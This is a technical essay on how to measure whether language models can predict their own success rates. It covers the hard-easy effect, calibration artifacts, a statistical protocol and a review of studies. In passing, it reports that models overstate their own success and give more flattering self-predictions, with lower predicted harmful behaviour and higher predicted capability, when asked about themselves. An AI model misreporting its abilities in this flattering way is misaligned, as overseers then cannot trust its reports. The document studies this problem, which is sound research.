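People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A language model can show the same pattern without any bias, even though it may seem to misjudge itself in a way that depends on difficulty.

A forecaster that always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated. But when the base rate is near one half, grouping tasks by true success rate makes this forecaster look underconfident on easy tasks, overconfident on hard ones and exactly right on boundary tasks. Grouping this way can therefore make a decline near the boundary look smaller, or produce an apparent improvement there.

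The same happens to some degree with any calibrated forecaster whose knowledge is incomplete. If a forecaster is calibrated, the tasks that receive the prediction q have an average success rate of q. It follows that the covariance between predictions and success rates equals the variance of the predictions, so the slope of a straight line fitted to the predictions against the success rates is

slope = variance of q / variance of p.

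The slope is 1 for the informed forecaster and 0 for the constant one. For the overclaiming forecaster, with its 0.95 relabelled as 0.8, the slope is 0.135/0.162, or 0.83. A slope below 1 means that predictions rise more slowly than success rates, which is the hard-easy effect. Here the shortfall measures missing information about the tasks, as the grouping loss does.

**Random error in the predictions** has a similar effect. Studies of human judgement that grouped judgements by objective probability generally found underconfidence, while those that grouped them by stated probability often found overconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that people whose underlying judgements were accurate could produce both of these apparently contradictory results if their stated numbers contained random error.

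Suppose that one time in five, the informed forecaster mistakenly states the success rate of a task drawn at random from the 100. Grouping its predictions by true rate makes it look underconfident, because its average statement on easy tasks falls from 0.95 to 0.86. Grouping the same predictions by stated probability makes it look overconfident, because only 86% of attempts succeed on the tasks where it states 0.95. A researcher who reports only one grouping could therefore report either bias, even though the forecaster has neither.

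The way overconfidence is calculated also contributes. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that the hard-easy effect in human studies almost disappears after controlling for two problems. The first is that the share of correct answers is used to measure difficulty and is also subtracted from average confidence to measure overconfidence, so a set of questions with unlucky results looks harder and makes the person look more overconfident. The second is that the probability scale has ends, so errors in stated confidence can only go down from the top and up from the bottom.

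Noisy sorting has the same effect on the informed forecaster. On tasks with four successes in four attempts, its average prediction is 0.93 and the measured rate is 1. On tasks with no successes, its average prediction is 0.07 and the measured rate is 0. It appears underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, even though it has the true success rate for every task.

In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the exact conditions for the effect and concluded that almost any kind of judge will show it in realistic situations. If good and bad judges both show the effect, a researcher can learn little from it about which kind they are studying.

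The choice of questions can also make a calibrated forecaster overconfident. Suppose a benchmark's designer runs each of the 100 tasks once and keeps only those the model fails. On average, 2 easy, 10 boundary and 38 hard tasks remain, and fresh attempts at them succeed 17.6% of the time. The constant forecaster still predicts 50%, so it is overconfident by about 32 percentage points. The informed forecaster's predictions average 17.6%, so the selection doesn't make it overconfident. Researchers who choose questions because they look tricky can cause the same problem without running the model.

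These explanations don't account for all overconfidence. Harvey (1997), reviewing research on human confidence, found that some remained even after researchers corrected the choice of questions. Harvey also objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection is also relevant to language models, because missing information and unbiased slips change how a model's errors are distributed across difficulty but not its average prediction over all tasks. They therefore can't explain why the models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their average success on more than a thousand coding tasks.

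To tell missing information from bias, a researcher can group the same predictions twice, once by stated probability and once by the tasks' success rates. If gaps between predicted and actual success appear only in the second grouping, the model is calibrated but can't fully distinguish its tasks. If both groupings show gaps but in opposite directions, random error in the predictions is a likely cause, and asking the model for several predictions per task would show how large that error is. For claims about difficulty, excess loss in each group is a safer measure than average overconfidence, because the researcher can split it into grouping loss, miscalibration and inconsistency between repeated predictions.

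### Distortions and remedies

| Effect | Decline near the boundary looks | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy follows the base rate of each group | Larger | A rule that knows only the group's base rate scores about as well | Subtract the score of each group's own rule, or use excess loss |
| The model hedges towards one half | Smaller | Average predictions barely differ between easy, boundary and hard tasks | Relabel predictions with one set of values for all tasks, and report discrimination |
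| The model learns a low base rate | Larger | ECE falls sharply but skill stays near zero | Compare the model with a rule that always states the base rate |
| The researcher sorts and scores on the same attempts | Larger in calibration measures, smaller in corrected excess loss | Errors change when fresh attempts replace the old ones | Sort on one set of attempts and score on another |
| The researcher sorts on few attempts and scores on fresh ones | Smaller | Fresh attempts at "boundary" tasks often all agree | Use more attempts with a fixed band, or an outside measure of difficulty |
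| The researcher groups calibrated predictions by true success rate | Smaller if the base rate is near one half | Gaps disappear when the grouping is by stated probability | Report both groupings, and split the excess loss into its parts |

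## Testing whether self-knowledge is worse near the boundary

Larger prediction errors on boundary tasks can come from chance in the outcomes, from estimates that are equally imprecise everywhere, or from estimates that get worse there. Researchers can separate these causes by scoring corrected excess loss on fresh attempts and comparing it between groups of tasks. The result still depends on how they measure the size of an error, and a good result alone doesn't show that the model knows anything specific to itself.

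### What each cause predicts

If chance is the only source of error, the model's predictions exactly match its success rates, both on tasks with a rate of 0.55, near the middle of the boundary region, and on tasks with a rate of 0.8, outside it. Its Brier score is worse at 0.55, but its excess loss is zero at both rates.

Now suppose the model's estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, whatever the true rate. The excess loss is 0.01 at true rates of both 0.55 and 0.8. But the estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.5 31% of the time when the true rate is 0.55, and only about 0.1% of the time when it is 0.8. The margin-for-error principle describes this situation.

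If the model's estimates really are worse near the boundary, their errors might have a standard deviation of 0.2 at a success rate of 0.55 and still 0.1 at 0.8. The excess loss would then be 0.04 near the boundary and 0.01 away from it.

| Source of error | Brier score at 0.8 and 0.55 | Excess loss at 0.8 and 0.55 | Wrong side of one half at 0.8 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.16, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0%, 0% |
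| Chance and equally precise estimates | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1%, 31% |
| Chance and worse estimates near the boundary | 0.17, 0.29 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.1%, 40% |

The Brier score gets worse near the boundary in every row, but the excess loss increases there only in the last row. Excess loss is also more sensitive than a count of wrong judgements. Doubling the error at 0.55 quadruples the excess loss but raises the share of estimates on the wrong side of the boundary only from 31% to 40%.

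### The protocol

1. Write down the claim before collecting any data. An example is "on coding tasks, this model's squared error in predicting its success rate is larger where the rate is between 0.25 and 0.75 than where it is above 0.9 or below 0.1". The claim should name the model, its settings, the scale of the error and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Choose tasks across the whole range of success rates, with the same kinds of work at every level. Otherwise a difference between bookkeeping and programming could look like an effect of difficulty.
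3. Ask for a self-prediction at least five times per task, each time in a new conversation and with some variation in the wording. Average the answers, but keep the individual ones to measure how much they vary.
4. Run a set of attempts, for instance ten per task, and use them only to sort the tasks into groups with fixed limits.
5. Run a second set of attempts and compute the corrected excess loss for each task from these alone.
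6. Compare the average excess loss of the boundary tasks with that of the easy tasks and of the hard tasks. Then relabel the predictions, using one set of values for all tasks, and compare again. Report how much the average prediction differs between groups, because a model that hedges can hide a decline.
7. Draw tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's predictions and attempts together, and recompute the differences. The middle 95% of the results from a thousand such draws is the interval to report.

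The second step may need a different set of tasks for each model. On the 25 banking tasks of *Bank-World*, in one setting, an Opus model solved six tasks in all eight attempts, but a Gemini model solved no task every time. The same 25 tasks would therefore include no clear group of easy tasks for Gemini.

The last step resamples whole tasks, as *Blind Spots* does for its Brier scores, because treating repeated attempts as separate cases would make the interval too narrow.

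The protocol clearly separates the two forecasters on the 100 tasks of the invented example, with ten attempts for sorting and ten for scoring. About 19 tasks land in the boundary group, including one that belongs elsewhere. The informed forecaster's average excess loss in that group is 0, with a standard error of 0.008. The overclaiming forecaster's is about 0.19, with a standard error of 0.035, compared with practically 0 on the easy and hard tasks. However, the overclaiming forecaster's error of 0.45 is very large, and real declines in self-knowledge may be much smaller.

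### The scale of the error

A model's estimates cannot stay equally precise all the way to the ends of the probability scale. At a success rate of 0.95, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put 31% of the estimates above 1. If the model states 1 in those cases, its average excess loss is 0.006, compared with 0.010 at a rate of one half. The researcher would therefore find slightly worse self-knowledge near the boundary, but only because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1.

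Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 2.94 when p is 0.95. Suppose a model's estimates are always wrong by exactly 1 in log-odds, half of them too high and half too low. Its estimate is then 0.73 or 0.27 on a task with a success rate of 0.5, and 0.98 or 0.87 on a task with a success rate of 0.95.

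| Measure of error | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (excess Brier loss) | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Excess log score | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| Error in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster whose log-odds are off by the same small amount δ on every question gets sharply worse near the boundary, moderately worse, or no worse, depending on whether we measure squared error, excess log score, or error in log-odds. A change of δ in log-odds moves a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The squared error is therefore roughly p²(1 − p)²δ² and the excess log score roughly p(1 − p)δ²/2, and both are largest when p is one half.

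The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A forecaster that is always wrong by 0.04 in probability has the same squared error everywhere. In log-odds, its error is 0.16 at a rate of 0.5 but averages 1.14 at a rate of 0.95, so its self-knowledge seems far worse near the boundary.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Squared error suits decisions about single tasks when the stakes vary. Suppose the gain from success and the loss from failure add up to one dollar, so that the threshold for accepting a task equals the loss, t. Accepting then earns p − t on average, where p is the true probability of success. A model that predicts q makes the wrong choice only when t lies between p and q. If all thresholds are equally likely, it earns (q − p)²/2 less on average than it would by always choosing correctly, so an error of 0.04 loses the same amount at any success rate.

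Log-odds are better when a job consists of many tasks that must all succeed. An agent with a success rate of 0.95 on each of 20 tasks finishes the job 36% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.99 does so 82% of the time. The same 0.04 difference between 0.50 and 0.54 has no practical effect, because the job almost never succeeds at either rate.

The excess log score measures how quickly outcomes would show that a prediction is wrong. At an excess of 0.12 per attempt, it takes about 25 attempts on average to make the true rate 20 times as probable as the stated one. At 0.025, it takes about 120.

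The researcher should choose the main scale before seeing the results, based on how people will use the predictions. Reporting results on the other scales shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice. The overclaiming forecaster is worse near the boundary on every scale, because it makes no error elsewhere. If self-knowledge looks worse near the boundary in squared error but not in log-odds, the researcher should claim only that errors in probability are larger there, since a model with the same log-odds error on every task would produce the same result.

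Easy and hard tasks should also stay in separate groups, because averaging them would hide differences in error. A model that always overestimates its success rate by 1 in log-odds has a squared error of 0.001 when the true rate is 0.95 but 0.006 when it is 0.05.

Of the three measures, only squared error is easy to estimate with few attempts per task. If every attempt at a task succeeds, the log-odds of the measured rate are infinite. An excess log score calculated from measured rates is too high by about 1/(2k), where k is the number of attempts. With 20 attempts that is 0.025, as large as the true excess at 0.95 in the table. A better method is to use maximum likelihood to fit a model that gives each group its own average error and spread in log-odds.

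### How many tasks and attempts

Suppose a model states 0.7 on boundary tasks where its success rate is 0.5. Its excess loss is 0.04. On a single attempt, its Brier score is 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after a failure, so the average is 0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.2/√100, or 0.02. The excess is two standard errors, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 tasks.

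This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the researcher already knows the irreducible loss to be 0.25. The corrected excess loss doesn't need that assumption but is noisier. For a task with success rate p and an error of d = q − p in the prediction, its variance over k attempts is

4d²p(1 − p)/k + 2p²(1 − p)²/(k(k − 1)).

For the model that predicts 0.7, two attempts per task give a standard deviation of 0.29, so an 80% chance of detection requires about 400 tasks. Five attempts per task reduce this to about 70 tasks, and ten reduce it to about 26. The total number of attempts falls from 800 to 350 to 260, so in this example repeating tasks requires fewer attempts than adding new ones.

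That holds only because the model makes the same error on every task. If the error varies, a small set of tasks may include too many bad predictions or too few, and repeating those tasks can't correct this. The next table shows the standard error of the average excess loss, for a fixed total of 1,000 scoring attempts, for the model that always predicts 0.7 and for one that predicts 0.95 on a random half of the boundary tasks and 0.5 on the rest.

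| Tasks and attempts per task | States 0.7 on all tasks | States 0.95 on half and 0.5 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 2 attempts | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 200 tasks, 5 attempts | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 100 tasks, 10 attempts | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 20 tasks, 50 attempts | 0.007 | 0.025 |

The best number of scoring attempts per task is about 1 + 0.35/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the true excess loss across boundary tasks. For the second model τ is 0.10, which gives four or five attempts. Beyond that, adding tasks is a better use of the budget than adding attempts. A pilot study can provide a rough estimate of τ.

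The usual advice for measuring average performance favours new tasks even more strongly. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on programming problems, recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. The first few repeats are more useful for measuring excess loss than for measuring an average score, because the researcher needs them to remove the irreducible loss.

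Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between performance on a fixed benchmark and performance on the wider population of tasks behind it. A claim about "coding tasks" concerns the wider population. More attempts at the same tasks can make the benchmark estimate as precise as anyone wants, but even perfectly known success rates on 20 tasks leave doubt about the tasks outside the benchmark.

Tasks from the same source provide partly overlapping information. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this overlap for estimates of average success on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from a small number of software projects. Twenty tasks from each of two projects provided only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random, while five tasks from each of eight projects provided about as much as 40 random ones. If a researcher's tasks are clustered by source, the resampling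 in step 7 should draw whole clusters.

Most of the scoring attempts should go to the boundary tasks, because outcomes vary most there. If a forecaster states the exact success rates and each task gets five attempts, the corrected excess loss has a standard deviation of 0.079 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.015 at 0.95.

### Whether a good prediction is self-knowledge

A model may predict its success well only because it knows which tasks language models find hard. In *Blind Spots*, the large model GLM-5.2 gave itself an 88% chance on a task about authentication over a network connection and solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its prediction. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave itself the same chance and failed all 32 times. One task is weak evidence, but it shows why a low excess loss needs a control.

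The simplest control is to ask the question without referring to the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar did this on nine evaluations of behaviour, including capability, bias, giving in to pushback and cheating on tasks. They tested twelve model entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each run with and without reasoning. For every model and evaluation, they estimated the highest correlation that noise allowed, and they left out cases where the behaviour was too noisy or too constant to predict.

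When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average, as reported earlier. When the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the personal one. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35, though probably partly because averaging removes random error. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

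Frontier models' predictions also fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own, though they were slightly more accurate than the small models' predictions on the four evaluations used for the comparison (0.36 against 0.32). The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was to make the answers more flattering, with lower predicted rates of harmful behaviour and higher predicted scores on capability. Some of the overconfidence in self-predictions may therefore come from the wording of the question.

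These results are weaker evidence about predictions of success than about other behaviour. On the capability evaluation, exam subjects that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to individual models, compared with about 97% on evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies. Even perfect self-knowledge could therefore hardly improve on predictions based on which subjects are hard in general. The 4% depends on which models were compared, and it describes whole subjects. Difficulty may well vary more between models on individual tasks near a model's boundary.

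#### When one model predicts another's success

Another control is to have a different model make the predictions. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU exam questions. When the models were given the answer along with the question, Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, apparently because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

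Those two accuracies are less informative than they look, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and a rule that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. Xiao and colleagues provide a more convincing comparison, using AUROC. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own record of right and wrong answers and another on the records of eight models. The second copy was better at judging Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The predictors saw the answers, so the result concerns judging finished work, but it suggests that experience with many models helps more than being the model that gave the answers.

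Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's on the same question. On full test sets, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's well.

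Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity predicted its correctness slightly better than outside sources did. When the outside sources included a larger model, the gain in AUROC ranged from 0 to 0.034. On mathematics problems, a model's own activity still had no consistent advantage. They suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem by reading it.

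Selecting questions on which models disagree has a drawback, because it selects by outcome. Suppose two models have the same success rate on each of the 100 tasks in the invented example and attempt each task once. On average, they disagree on 17.6 tasks by chance alone, including ten boundary tasks. Self-knowledge could not help predict which model would be right. Ashuach and colleagues found much lower AUROCs on questions where models disagreed and attribute this to greater uncertainty near the boundary, which fits the lower AUROC ceiling there. Sampling several answers to each question would distinguish questions where the models' success rates really differ from those where one model was lucky.

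Studies of other kinds of self-prediction have conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about how each behaves, and a model trained on claims about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models predicted which considerations a forecast would depend on, and were at most slightly more accurate about their own forecasts than about another model's. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped to predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence that models have some private information about themselves, but explaining an answer is a different task from estimating a success rate.

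#### Adding the control to the protocol

As a control, a researcher can ask an outside model with the same information to predict the same attempts. The irreducible loss cancels when the two models' losses are compared, so one scoring attempt per task is enough, though the researcher still needs repeated attempts to sort the tasks.

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.01 on easy tasks and 0.09 on boundary tasks, and the outside model's is 0.02 and 0.10. Both models' estimates are much worse near the boundary, but the first model's advantage is 0.01 in both groups, so boundary tasks are probably harder for anyone to judge. If that advantage shrank near the boundary, it would be evidence that the model's self-knowledge in particular gets worse there.

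The outside model should be about as capable as the model being tested, since a stronger model may predict more accurately because of its general knowledge. A better design has two models each predict both itself and the other, so that a difference in general forecasting skill affects both the self-predictions and the predictions about the other model.

### What published studies report

No study seems to have reported excess loss by success-rate group for a recent frontier model. Several have some of the necessary data, and a few of their averages give some information about excess loss.

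*Blind Spots* comes closest to the protocol. It has five self-predictions and up to 32 attempts per task, on 100 tasks in one benchmark and 89 in another, but it gives only averages for each model. These are the results on the set of 100:

| Model | Success rate | Average overconfidence | Brier score | Score of the base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
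| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

None of the three models beat the base-rate rule. Squaring a model's average overconfidence gives a minimum for its excess loss, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This minimum is 0.02 for GLM-5.2, 0.05 for Tmax-9B and 0.14 for Qwen3.5-9B. These figures could come from boundary tasks, hard tasks or both.

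*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a model's predictions of its own success on 87 open problems in geometry. The model solved nine (10%), but its stated probabilities averaged 62% and its Brier score was 0.351. The irreducible loss can't be larger than the base-rate rule's score, which is 0.093 here, so the excess loss must have been at least about 0.26, which is clearly too large to be luck. However, the study groups its results by stated probability, and because the model solved so few problems, most were probably far beyond it rather than near its boundary.

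Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, obtained an AUROC of 0.859 from the confidence that gpt-oss-120b stated before answering competition mathematics problems. They ran each problem once with deterministic decoding, so the result shows that the model could rank the problems, but it doesn't show how close the stated confidence was to the model's success rates.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers more of the frontier models, with three runs of each, but reports only overall scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, 0.103, but their accuracies were 76% and 83%. The base-rate rule would have scored 0.18 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini, so Claude's confidence improved on the rule by about twice as much as Gemini's did.

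*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' confidence on questions at four levels of difficulty. The models were more overconfident on the harder questions and tended towards underconfidence on the easier ones. This is the hard-easy effect again, and it doesn't show whether the estimates are least accurate on questions of middling difficulty.

Yang and colleagues measured small models' success rates with 100 answers per question, more than the protocol needs, but they averaged the errors over whole question sets. Anyone with their data or the *Blind Spots* data could run most of the test without new attempts. With 32 attempts per task, 16 could be used to sort the tasks and 16 to score the predictions. If 20 of the 100 tasks were near the boundary and a model's predictions for them were all off by 0.2, the excess loss would be 0.04, with a standard error of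 about 0.012.
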